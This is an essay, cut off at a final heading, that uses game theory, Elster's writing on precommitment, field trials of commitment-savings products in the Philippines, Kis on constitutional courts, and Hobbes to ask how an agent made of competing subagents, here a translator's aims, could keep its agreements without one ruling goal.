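# Constitutions, precommitment and checks and balances as models of how a composite agent could govern itself

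## What it means to treat one agent as a political body

A composite agent is an agent whose behaviour results from several parts with partly different aims. Countries and firms are composite agents, and since Plato compared the soul to a city, many writers have described a single person as one too. Political theory offers several devices for holding such an agent together without giving any one part final authority over every decision. A constitution sets out who may decide what, by which procedure, and how those rules may change. Precommitment means acting now to remove or penalise a choice one expects to make later. Checks and balances let one office block or punish another. These devices were developed among people, who can talk, vote, sue and leave, and it is an open question how well they work when the members are the aims of one mind.

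A translator has a long book to finish, and she also wants to stay fit and see her friends. On Sunday she makes a plan to stop work at six, run on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and be in bed by eleven on weeknights. On Tuesday a difficult page keeps her at her desk until eight, and she misses her run. On Wednesday dinner with friends goes on until one, and she translates badly the next day. Her work, health and leisure would each have done better if she had kept to the plan all week. On any given evening, though, each would do better still with an exception in its own favour. What could make these three interests keep their agreement?

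Her three wishes are subagents, which are parts of a composite agent to which an observer can ascribe preferences of their own. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) gives the desires to eat, sleep and play as examples, and extends the idea to competing tendencies inside a language model. Here, a subagent "wants" something if it regularly pushes behaviour in that direction. It need not think or have any model of the other parts.

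### One ranking for everything

The translator would have no need of an agreement if she had a ruling goal, a single ranking of outcomes that settles every conflict among the parts. The usual way to write one down is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since acts rarely have certain outcomes, the theory ranks acts by expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes. The weights are the outcomes' probabilities:

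EU(act) = Σ p(outcome | act) × u(outcome)

Suppose the translator is deciding at six on Thursday how to spend her evening. A run is worth 8 if it stays dry and 2 if it rains, and the chance of rain is one half, so the run has an expected utility of 5. Two more hours of work have a 70 per cent chance of finishing the chapter, which is worth 8, and are otherwise worth 1, so their expected utility is 5.9. Dinner with friends is worth a certain 5.5. Work has the highest expected utility, so she works. If the forecast rules out rain, the run rises to 8 and she runs instead. Health, work and leisure only contribute to these numbers and have nothing to bargain over. The method always gives an answer, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Its rankings never form a cycle, because if x exceeds y and y exceeds z, then x exceeds z.

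All this assumes that the numbers exist. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, described this as a common assumption among economists and philosophers, who tend to treat an individual's choices as much less troublesome than a group's. A theorem supports the assumption by showing that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, an observer can interpret them as maximising expected utility on a scale that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. But the theorem doesn't explain how a person comes to choose consistently, and a person with three quarrelling subagents may not choose consistently.

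An agent can fall short in two well-known ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an example of each. In one, Kay finds a six-day beach holiday with her children neither better nor worse than a two-month painting course. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday, but it does not, so she has no common measure for the two goods. Missing comparisons of this kind need not be a defect. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* models an agent as a committee that must agree unanimously, and such a committee can act without wasting anything and still lack a preference between two options.

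Circular preferences are a worse problem. Jay prefers a stimulating, badly paid job to a middling one, and the middling one to a dull, well-paid one. But he prefers the dull job to the stimulating one, because only in that comparison is the gap in pay large enough to matter to him. An agent with preferences like these can lose money. Suppose someone ranks three computers in a circle, owns one of them, and has a hundred dollars. If he pays a dollar each time he trades for a computer he prefers, after three trades he has his original computer and 97 dollars. A ruling goal prevents such losses, while an arrangement without one has to prevent them by other means or accept them.

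### When the parts have something to agree on

If no ruling goal exists, one can ask whether the subagents have anything to gain from an agreement before asking what would hold it together. Formal work on this is at an early stage. The essay *Hierarchical Agency* describes the lack of a good mathematical formalism for agents composed of agents as a critical gap in AI safety research, and calls for one in which the whole is the same type of object as its parts.

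Lee and colleagues' model meets that demand. They represent each subagent as a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes it favours, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that probability. They form the composite's distribution by "logarithmic pooling", which means raising each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplying the results together, and rescaling so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

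Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible outcomes and two subagents differ, one can gain only if the other loses. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose the health subagent puts 60 per cent on a long walk with friends, just under 40 per cent on the gym and one chance in ten thousand on the sofa, and the leisure subagent has the same numbers with gym and sofa swapped. With equal weights, the pool puts about 98 per cent on the walk, and each subagent's expected utility rises from about −0.67 to about −0.60. The gain comes from a third option that both already liked. It disappears if the composite simply averages the two distributions, which amounts to choosing a dictator by lot. Lee and colleagues show that under that rule no group can make one member better off without making another worse off.

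Their condition compares joining with acting alone, so it doesn't address the translator's difficulty, which is the choice between keeping an agreement and breaking it while the others keep it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study the difficulty through a story about two bank robbers. In the version in Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the prosecutor can convict each robber of a firearms offence, which carries two years. If one robber gives evidence against the other, she can add ten years to the other's sentence for the robbery. She offers each of them one year off for giving evidence. Doing so saves a robber a year whatever his partner does, so both give evidence and each serves eleven years. If both had stayed silent, each would have served two.

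The translator's work and leisure subagents can have the same relationship. Each can keep the plan or break it. The table gives their payoffs for one week, with the work subagent's first.

| | Leisure keeps the plan | Leisure breaks the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Work keeps the plan** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Work breaks the plan** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If leisure keeps the plan, work gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If leisure breaks the plan, work gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Work therefore does better by breaking the plan whatever leisure does, and the same holds for leisure, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. Mutual breach is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Any game has this form if its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. T is the temptation payoff for breaking the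 plan alone (here 5), R the reward when both keep it (3), P the punishment when both break it (1) and S the sucker's payoff for keeping it alone (0).

The dilemma requires conflicting ends, but not selfishness. Andreou borrows a case from the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf in which perfectly selfless survivors of a shipwreck have one biscuit left. Each leaves it for the others, and all of them starve. The conflicting ends can also belong to one person at different times. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement may prefer, every month, that her later selves do the saving.

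The dilemma also needs no common measure of the two players' payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that none of the inequalities compares one player's payoffs with the other's, so multiplying all of leisure's numbers by a hundred would change nothing. This matters for composite agents because ruling by a single goal requires weighing an hour of work against an hour with friends on one scale. An agreement between the two subagents requires only that each can tell which outcomes are better for itself, and by how much relative to its other outcomes.

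### Repetition and patience

The translator's subagents meet again next week, so they are in a repeated game, where a player can respond to a breach in a later round, as it could not in a single game. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games without one.

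The difference is large in theory. If both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it because they have no future rounds to protect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last, so they defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people mostly do not defect until the final few rounds, which suggests that they have less foresight, and less certainty about each other, than the argument assumes. Still, a known end date weakens any agreement that rests on repetition, and the translator's work subagent has such a date if her book is due on 30 June.

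Where there is no known last round, everything turns on how much the future counts. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 giving the present worth of one unit of benefit received one round later. One can also read it as the probability that there will be another round; the mathematics is nearly the same. Suppose both subagents follow the rule that game theorists call "grim trigger": keep the plan until the other breaks it, and after that break it for ever. Keeping the plan in every round is worth

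3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

Breaking it now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2, and in general when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With δ = 0.8, keeping the plan is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 9. If δ falls to 0.3, keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4, so the agreement fails even though the payoffs in the table haven't changed. The threat behind the rule is credible because once the plan has collapsed, neither subagent gains by being the only one to keep it.

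Milder rules can work too. Tit for Tat, which keeps the agreement in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The "folk theorem" of repeated games implies that the same game has equilibria with almost any amount of cooperation. Constant mutual breach is one of them however patient the players are, so two far-sighted subagents can be stuck at 1 and 1 forever, each responding sensibly to the other.

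### Three ways an agreement can hold

An outside enforcer, someone who is not a party to an agreement, can make it hold by judging and punishing breaches. A penalty of 3 for every breach would reduce the 5 in the table to 2 and the 1 to −2, so keeping the plan would be the better choice whatever the other subagent did. The translator might give a friend some money to hold until she has done her runs. The friend is outside her, but a part of her own mind that judged and punished the rest would not be, and we would still have to explain what kept that part to the rules.

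Precommitment changes the options themselves. If she leaves her laptop at the office at six, the work subagent can't choose a breach. Andreou notes that such devices can make defection impossible or just extremely burdensome, but she denies that failing to use one shows a person never cared much about the goal. A suitable device may be hard to find, and a procrastinator can put off setting it up, like everything else.

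The remaining option is self-enforcement, in which each party keeps the agreement because it does better by complying, given what the others will do. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes a strict form in which no third party decides whether a violation has occurred or what damages are due. The injured party can only end the agreement, and each side weighs the gain from a violation against the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out. In the translator's case, the gain is 2 now and the loss is 2 in every later week, which again gives the threshold of one half.

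Under Telser's definition, whether an agreement holds also depends on how quickly breaches are detected. If leisure noticed a breach only after two weeks, work could collect 5 twice before the agreement ended, and δ would have to be at least 0.71. Subagents that share one memory may catch each other quickly, but one of them could just as easily be good at disguising its breaches, for example by passing off an evening's idling as research for the book.

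Ngo's *Coalitional agency* asks what would make agreements between subagents binding without external enforcement. Ngo compares such agents to countries, particularly the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since. The worry is that an agent's later versions will come under heavy pressure to break commitments made by earlier, more ignorant versions. Ngo tentatively answers with an argument from symmetry. If I break my past self's commitments, what will stop my future self from breaking mine? The argument has some force, but Ngo offers it as speculation, and the folk theorem gives a reason for caution, since mutual betrayal among successive selves can be as stable as trust.

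The question, then, is whether checks spread over several parts can replace a ruling goal, and what the agent loses if they do. The table shows part of the loss. Under grim trigger, after a single lapse, even an honest mistake, both subagents lose 2 a week from then on. An agent with one ranking never has this loss because it has nobody to punish, but it also has no part with the standing to object when the ranking is wrong.

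## Precommitment, from Ulysses to constitutions

Precommitment prevents a lapse instead of punishing it. If the translator leaves her laptop at the office at six, she can't work until eight, so her other interests have no breach to punish. Most modern discussion of the idea goes back to the social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), named after an episode in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his men put wax in their ears, tie him to the mast and keep him there, however much he begs, until the ship has passed the island.

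In *Ulises revisitado*, a later essay that partly criticizes his own book, Elster reduces the story to two moments. At time 1, a person wants to do A at time 2. He predicts that at time 2 he will want to do B, or will be unable to stop himself from doing it, so at time 1 he takes steps to prevent B. For Ulysses, A is sailing past the Sirens, B is swimming to their island, and the ropes prevent B. A person has reason to take such steps only if he foresees the change.

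Elster gives three reasons why a person's wishes might change so predictably. The first is passion, which he defines broadly enough to include drunkenness and craving as well as anger and fear. Passion can distort beliefs, as when a drunk guest persuades himself that he is fit to drive. It can drive out every other consideration, as when someone who had resolved to stay calm explodes when provoked. Or it can prevail even when the person knows better, as when a man who is giving up smoking accepts a cigarette. A large enough penalty may still deter the guest and the smoker, but it won't deter the man in a rage, because he isn't thinking about consequences. The second reason is the passing of time. Many people give the present so much extra weight that they put off saving or exercise whenever the planned day arrives, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. The third reason, discussed below,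 involves other players and doesn't require any weakness.

The ropes let the earlier Ulysses overrule the later one, which raises the question of what gives him that authority. The political philosopher János Kis sets out the usual justification in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). According to Kis, the model rests on a "cognitive asymmetry", because Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and deranged when he tries to cancel it. He identifies with the first decision and disowns the second, so the ropes help him live by his own decisions. The crew could threaten that, because he is now in their hands. They don't take over because he has told them exactly what to do and when to stop. If he had asked them to release him whenever they thought best, they would have been governing him.

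Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer the answer is fairly easy, because everyone knows what the song does and Ulysses mentioned the later order when he gave the earlier one. The question is harder in the everyday version in Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), where Ulysses is walking home from the office past a bar called the Sirens. He would rather have dinner and a good night's sleep, but he knows that if he goes any closer his friends will call him over and he will stay. A companion told to drag him past the door might wonder whether wanting a beer with his friends really means his judgment is impaired. The translator's quarrels are much more like this case than like Homer's.

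### Ropes, fines and waiting periods

Ropes make the unwanted act physically impossible. Elster takes a modern example from research on addiction. Jeannette, a cashier with two children, has just been paid when a boyfriend invites her to a party where there will be crack cocaine. She works out how much money her family needs for the coming week and leaves it with the friend who is minding the children. She tells the friend not to give it back before Monday, however much she begs.

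A weaker device leaves the act possible but adds a penalty. At a clinic in Denver, patients could write a self-incriminating letter and agree to random drug tests. One doctor addressed his to the state medical board, confessing that he had used cocaine and asking it to revoke his licence. If a test found cocaine, the clinic would post the letter. Elster explains that the doctor and Jeannette need different devices because an addict who is sober but fears a relapse can still weigh a penalty, while someone already under the influence may not be able to. In that case, only removing the option will help.

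Another method is delay. If savings take a month to turn into cash, their owner can still spend them, but not on impulse. Elster points out that the saver wants to guard against withdrawing the money for bad reasons while remaining free to withdraw it for good ones. *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of Elster's second book on the subject (2000), adds a further method, which is to avoid learning that an option exists. Some Norwegian politicians opposed exploring for oil north of the 62nd parallel, arguing that if anyone found oil there, the pressure to extract it would be irresistible. They lost, and Elster thinks events proved them right.

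Several of these methods depend on giving power to somebody else, such as a friend, a clinic or a crew. Anyone who can be relied on to ignore pleas for release will also ignore good reasons for it. Norway, for example, once allowed drug users to enter a hospital programme that they couldn't leave for three weeks. A patient who expected trouble at work might sensibly refuse to enter, because the staff would treat a genuine emergency as another excuse to leave. For some problems, no precommitment device may exist. People with bad tempers can't avoid every provocation, and Elster doubts that fines would deter reactions that bypass the thinking part of the brain.

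### Promises that need a penalty

Elster's third reason for precommitment is strategic, and it applies even to perfectly calm people. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) distinguishes strategic from non-strategic precommitment. The strategic kind is more relevant to an agent whose parts bargain with one another.

Suppose the translator's leisure subagent can give up Sunday afternoon so that work can finish a chapter, in return for a free evening on Monday. If leisure refuses, it gets a payoff of 2 and work gets 1. If leisure agrees and work keeps its promise, each gets 3. But once work has used Sunday, it can take Monday too, which gives work 4 and leisure 1. Leisure can foresee this, so it refuses, and both end up worse off than if work's promise had been believable. A device that reduces work's payoff by 2 if it takes Monday solves the problem. Work then gets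 only 2 for breaking its promise and 3 for keeping it, so leisure can safely agree, and work ends up with 3 instead of 1 because it can be punished.

Elster uses a game like this to show that even a worthwhile device may go unused. Suppose the payoffs are in money and the device costs 2.5 to install. The two players would gain 3 in total, but work would gain only 2, so it won't pay for the device alone. If leisure contributes in advance, work can keep the money and install nothing. If leisure promises to contribute afterwards, that promise is no more believable than work's original one. Firms can face the same difficulty with layoffs. A firm may want its workers to believe that it will dismiss people in order of seniority, because workers who feel secure are less likely to leave. But the workers know that in a crisis it would prefer to dismiss the least productive. A union able to enforce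 the promise would solve the problem, but unions also push up wages, so the firm may prefer to have no union even though workers then won't believe its promise.

### Commitment devices in field trials

Economists have tested whether people want such devices and whether the devices work. In the best-known trial, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients, whom they had assigned at random to three groups. The bank offered 710 clients in one group an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings total they chose. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction on withdrawals was its only added feature. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened one.

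After a year, average savings in the group assigned to the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about eight dollars) more than in the control group, a difference equal to about 81 per cent of what clients had held at the start. The average difference from the remaining group, whose members had only received a visit encouraging them to save, was not statistically significant, although people in the commitment group were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have raised their savings by over a fifth. The accounts restricted withdrawals but did not require further deposits, and half of them never held more than the opening 100 pesos. Only six of the 62 clients who had set a target sum reached it within the year.

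*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a later trial in which the same bank offered smokers a harsher contract. A smoker paid into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if he passed and gave it to charity if he failed. Eleven per cent of those offered the contract signed, and they put down 550 pesos on average, about a fifth of a month's income. The most informative result comes from a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose quit rate was somewhere between 9 and 15 per cent.

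That is a large effect for a smoking treatment, but 66 per cent of the people who signed failed to quit. Giné and colleagues suggest that some were overconfident, while others may have made a serious attempt that improved their chances later. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a network of poverty researchers, also notes that deposit collectors visited many clients frequently, and that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits and how much from the money.

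Another Philippine trial, described in *When Commitment Fails* (2014), published by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, let savers choose their own penalty. Clients promised a fixed weekly deposit and named the sum they would forfeit if they fell more than two deposits behind. Of those offered this contract, 27 per cent accepted. The offer raised bank savings by 429 pesos on average, compared with 148 pesos for the offer of a simpler account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55 per cent of those who signed the contract defaulted and paid the penalty. Behavioural measures suggested that they had overestimated their self-control and so chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. Of the clients with the simpler account, 79 per cent never made a second deposit.

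J-PAL (2021) reviewed twelve trials, covering twenty-one savings products, and found no single design that suits everyone. The high failure rates are a problem for Elster's picture, in which the earlier self sees clearly and the later self goes wrong. In these trials the earlier self often made the mistake, because people who designed their own commitments calmly and with advice made them too weak. Offering the devices still helped on average, so the failures aren't a reason to give up on precommitment, but they do count against giving the planning self final authority merely because it is calm.

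### The state at the mast

The constitutional chapter of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) opens with a passage in which the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza compares kings bound by law to Ulysses. The Persians worshipped their kings as gods, Spinoza writes, yet even the kings could not repeal an established law. He argues that a minister who refuses an order that contradicts the fundamental laws is still obeying the king, since those laws are the king's permanent decrees. Ulysses' companions obeyed him in the same way when they ignored his shouting. Kings follow Ulysses' example when they tell their judges to favour nobody, not even the king.

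The comparison fits Spinoza's king neatly because he is one man giving orders at two times. A democracy has no such person, but the political theorist Stephen Holmes defended precommitment for democracies too. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people living now. His answer, in Kis's account, is that individuals can't act together until they have settled on a way of deciding. If the procedure is open to challenge every time, they can't decide anything else. Framers who make the procedure hard to revise therefore enable later generations to act as well as restricting them. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to go mad, and it applies easily to the translator. If her three interests first had to agree on how to decide, they wouldn't settle what to do on Thursday evening in time.

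Elster's list of constitutional devices only partly matches his list for individuals. Delay appears on both, but he holds that supermajority requirements and the separation of powers have no counterpart in the individual case. That claim might fail for a composite agent, whose parts could in principle vote or hold separate powers.

Elster's clearest example of handing over power is an independent central bank, and again the reason is strategic. Suppose a government promises to keep inflation at zero. If unions and employers believe it and set wages accordingly, the government can then create jobs by expanding the money supply, because rising prices make labour cheaper in real terms. The unions know this, so they demand higher wages at the outset, and the country gets inflation without any extra jobs. This can happen even if the government has only the public interest in mind. Writing a fixed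 monetary rule into the constitution would make the promise believable but leave no room to respond to unexpected events, so many countries leave monetary policy to a bank that ministers can't instruct. Unlike Ulysses' crew, the bank exercises discretion, so somebody has to keep a check on it. Elster worries that its board might turn out to be disastrously rigid, and suggests letting a large majority of the legislature dismiss it.

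### Binding other people

By 2000 Elster had changed his mind about how far the comparison goes. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits an objection from his friend Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian, who held that people in politics want to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He adds that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

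The French constitution of 1791, for example, barred the king from stationing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature agreed. The constituent assembly remembered that in July 1789 Louis XVI had gathered troops around Versailles, where it was sitting, and that in September he had ordered a regiment from Flanders to march on Paris. The rule restrained the king, who had no part in making it. Elster also imagines an assembly in which 51 per cent favour strong property rights but expect to be outnumbered soon. They write those rights into the constitution and require a 67 per cent majority to remove them. One group has then bound its opponents and its successors, so it would be odd to say that the society has bound itself.

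Elster applies the same scrutiny to his own earlier work. *Ulysses and the Sirens* had described periodic elections as a way for the electorate to protect itself against its own impulsiveness. He now says that no electorate ever did this, and that he had inferred a purpose from a useful effect. A rule may benefit people by restraining them, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason, but that doesn't make it precommitment. He does accept some real cases, such as the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which deliberately created a constitutional court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws.

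Two further differences between a person and a society bear directly on composite agents. First, a person can use an outside party to bind herself, such as a bank that won't return her money for a year. A society has almost no outside party that could bind it, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and its members can always act outside the constitution. Second, Elster grants that individuals are divided too, and that in many acts of precommitment one part of a person protects itself against another. But he thinks one part of a divided individual governs and can plan ahead to restrain the short-sighted parts, whereas no group in a society has an inherent right to speak for everyone's long-term interest. Educated elites used to believe they had that right, and Elster regards most such claims as opportunistic.

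He concludes that controlling passion, the main reason for individual precommitment, is the least important reason for constitutions, which matter more for the stability they bring. A constitution may guard against a sudden passion but is unlikely to guard against a permanent one, because the people who draft it will share that passion. In Bulgaria, for example, hostility to the Turkish minority was strong, including in the assembly that wrote the 1991 constitution, and that constitution gave minorities the weakest protection of any of the new constitutions in Eastern Europe. Even that protection owed much to pressure from the Council of Europe.

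It is also unclear who is binding whom with the Philippine savings accounts. Giné and colleagues point out that a locked account can keep money from a spouse or relatives, whereas a contract to stop smoking is aimed at the smoker's own temptation. Ashraf and colleagues had considered this explanation and found mixed evidence. Married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open an account. But women whose answers showed more impatience about today than about later dates were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open one, as one would expect if they were binding themselves. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* summarises a follow-up suggesting that the accounts nonetheless shifted power at home. Married women with little bargaining power who received the offer spent 1,457 pesos more on sewing machines, kitchen appliances and similar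 goods.

### Disagreement is not derangement

According to Kis, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticized the comparison for different reasons. Waldron argues that settling on a procedure isn't precommitment, because a group that adopts majority voting has excluded no particular decision, while Ulysses has himself tied up to exclude one. He adds that a delay would be enough to protect a people from bouts of panic, which pass quickly and so can't justify rules that bind for generations.

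Kis concentrates on two other objections. The first is about disagreement. Ulysses at the mast is out of his mind, but a later majority that rejects the framers' principles may have reached its view carefully and in good faith. The distribution of opinion has changed, and nobody is entitled to treat the earlier opinion as the people's real one and the later opinion as a delusion. The second is about judgment. The crew had a simple order, to keep the ropes tied until the island was out of sight. A constitutional court must decide what abstract phrases about equality or liberty mean in cases the framers never considered. A people that hands such questions to judges is letting them make the decisions, whereas Ulysses had already made his and only needed the crew to carry it out.

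Both objections apply to the translator. On Tuesday at six, her work subagent has a difficult page open and a plausible reason to finish it, so it isn't enchanted. "Stop work at six" is a clear order, but a judge would have to decide whether she had broken a rule like "don't let the book crowd out everything else."

### Kis's reply

Kis accepts that politics differs from the story in both respects but denies that this defeats the idea of precommitment. He argues that what matters is that one procedure can be more likely than another to lead to correct decisions, even when everyone involved is sane and well-meaning. He calls this "epistemic asymmetry". Ulysses is a special case, in which one procedure is better because the person deciding under the other will be deranged. In other cases the difference may come from what people know or the incentives they face.

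His main illustration compares laws made by referendum with laws made by elected representatives. The case for referendums draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a vote between two options, one of them correct. If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. The largest electorate would therefore decide best if each voter's chance of being right stayed the same as the group grew, as the theorem assumes, but Kis thinks it falls. Studying an issue takes time, and it improves the result only if it leads the voter to vote correctly and her vote decides the outcome. Among millions of voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is close to zero, so it is rational to stay fairly ignorant, and on complicated questions ignorance may push voters in the same direction.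 If each voter's chance drops to 49 per cent, a majority of 101 is right only about 42 per cent of the time, and adding voters makes it worse. Representatives, unlike most voters, are paid for their time, have expert advice and cast votes that sometimes decide the outcome.

Kis argues that people who disagree about decisions can still agree about which procedure makes better ones, because evidence about information and incentives doesn't depend on the merits of any particular decision. For example, two citizens on opposite sides of a tax dispute can both see that one body has studied the question and another has not.

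He then applies the argument to courts. Representatives need votes, so they sometimes have to choose between losing an election and going along with a belief they know is mistaken. Even a conscientious politician may go along if the rival party would do more harm. This can damage a minority's rights. Judges who don't stand for election are free of this pressure, and a single person with a complaint can make them listen. So legislators have reason to accept review by a court without supposing that they themselves are mad or wicked, or that judges are unusually wise.

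Judges still can't be controlled the way Ulysses controlled his crew, because asking for someone's judgment is pointless if you dictate it in advance. Kis relies on correcting decisions afterwards instead of ordering them beforehand. Voters can remove their representatives at the next election. A legislature can overrule a court by amending the constitution, which should be difficult but possible, or it can revise the rejected law and make the court review it again. Kis accepts that whether courts protect rights better is an empirical question, and his argument leaves it open.

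I think the reply succeeds against the claim that precommitment needs a madman, but does less well against the worry about judgment. Correction afterwards is slow, and people may suffer a good deal while a broad coalition forms. Correction also requires a standard of correctness, which Kis has because he assumes that a self-governing community owes each member equal concern.

### Which part ties the ropes

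A composite agent without a ruling goal has no such standard readily available. Saying that the translator decides better on Sundays than on Tuesday evenings requires some measure of "better", and a measure that ranked every possible week would itself be a ruling goal. A weaker one may be enough. If work, health and leisure each do better by their own measures under the Sunday plan than under nightly improvisation, as they did in the table of payoffs for keeping and breaking the plan, then the plan is the better procedure, and no common scale is needed. Planning on Sunday has the advantage that no interest stands to gain an immediate reward, but she doesn't know how hard the page is until Tuesday. The savers who chose weak penalties had also planned in advance, so she would do well to judge her Sunday plans by how past ones turned out, and to revise them at the end of a week instead of in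 the middle of an evening.

Work might leave the laptop at the office in exchange for mornings without interruption. It would then be binding itself, as it did to make its promise about Monday believable. Or health and leisure might leave the laptop there on a day when the book is going badly and work has little influence. They would then be imposing a restraint on work, as the French assembly did on the king. The laptop ends up on the same desk either way, so the way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether work, judging by its own aims and knowing what it gets in return, would accept the restraint. If it wouldn't, it will probably look for a way around it, perhaps by keeping a copy of the manuscript on her phone.

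One part may also do the planning for all the others, as Elster supposes happens in a divided individual. Precommitment then works much as it did for Ulysses, but it is a tool by which one part rules instead of an alternative to such rule. Such a planner also has trouble making promises that the other parts can rely on. Elster describes the Chinese leadership of the 1980s, which had allowed farmers to work land privately and may have wanted to assure them that it would not interfere later. It had no way to do so, because it held all the power and could not make itself unable to use it. Farmers often spent their profits on luxuries instead of investing them in the land. Similarly, the part that wants leisure has little reason to give up Sunday in return for Monday if the planner can change the plan on Monday morning.

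In one respect the translator is better placed than a society, because she can rely on restraints outside herself, such as an office that locks and friends who can hold her money. These can control where her laptop is and what she spends, but they can't stop her from thinking about the difficult page all through dinner. Only another part of her could do that, and it would need to be strong enough to resist the part that wants to work and have some reason not to use that strength for its own purposes.

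## Hobbes's argument for a single enforcer

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people who want peace have to accept a ruler strong enough to abuse his power. In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after almost ten years of civil war, he argued that a group can rely on its agreements only if it has a sovereign. The sovereign is a person or assembly that has final power to judge and punish and is under no one else's power. If Hobbes's reasoning also holds inside a single mind, checks and balances among the translator's aims can't work, and one aim has to rule the others.

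### Seven steps to a sovereign

Hobbes spreads the argument over several chapters. In order, it goes like this.

1. Whoever performs first under an agreement takes a risk. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes considers two people who each promise to do something later. The first to act has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger.
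2. Only fear can make up for this weakness. Some people keep their word out of pride, but Hobbes thinks they are too rare to count on. He adds in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, that the punishment must be greater than the benefit people expect from a breach.
3. The punishment has to come from a power over both parties, since nobody is a fit judge in his own cause. Unity against a common enemy is not enough. In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes argues that allies go back to fighting each other once they have won.
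4. People can create such a power if each agrees with every other to treat whatever one man or assembly does for the common peace as his own act.
5. The sovereign promises nothing in return. According to chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, he can't contract with the people as a body, because they are not yet a body when they choose him. Separate contracts with each person would be void, because each has adopted the sovereign's acts as his own. And if some subjects alleged a breach while others denied it, they would have no judge to decide the matter and would have to fight.
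6. The sovereign's powers must stay together. A ruler who gives up the army keeps the courts in vain, since he can't carry out their judgments, and one who gives up taxation can't maintain the army. Hobbes blamed the civil war on a widespread belief that king, Lords and Commons shared these powers.
7. Nobody can have the power to judge the sovereign, because that person would then be the sovereign.

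The first two steps describe the translator's trouble with her weekend, when leisure wouldn't give up Sunday because work could then take Monday too. The third step is more doubtful, and some of the evidence against it comes from Hobbes himself. In chapter 15 he answers a character he calls the Fool, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would benefit. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that no alliance will accept or keep a known promise-breaker except by mistake, which he can't rely on for his safety.

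The allies in this reply have no sovereign over them and punish a breach by refusing further dealings, as the parties do in Telser's self-enforcing agreements. Hobbes limits the reply to cases where one side has already performed or where some power can compel performance. But if the second party has good reason to perform once the first has, the first has less to fear than step 1 suggests. Hobbes could still say that angry or greedy people won't follow this reasoning, but his argument would then depend on how many such people there are.

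### The regress

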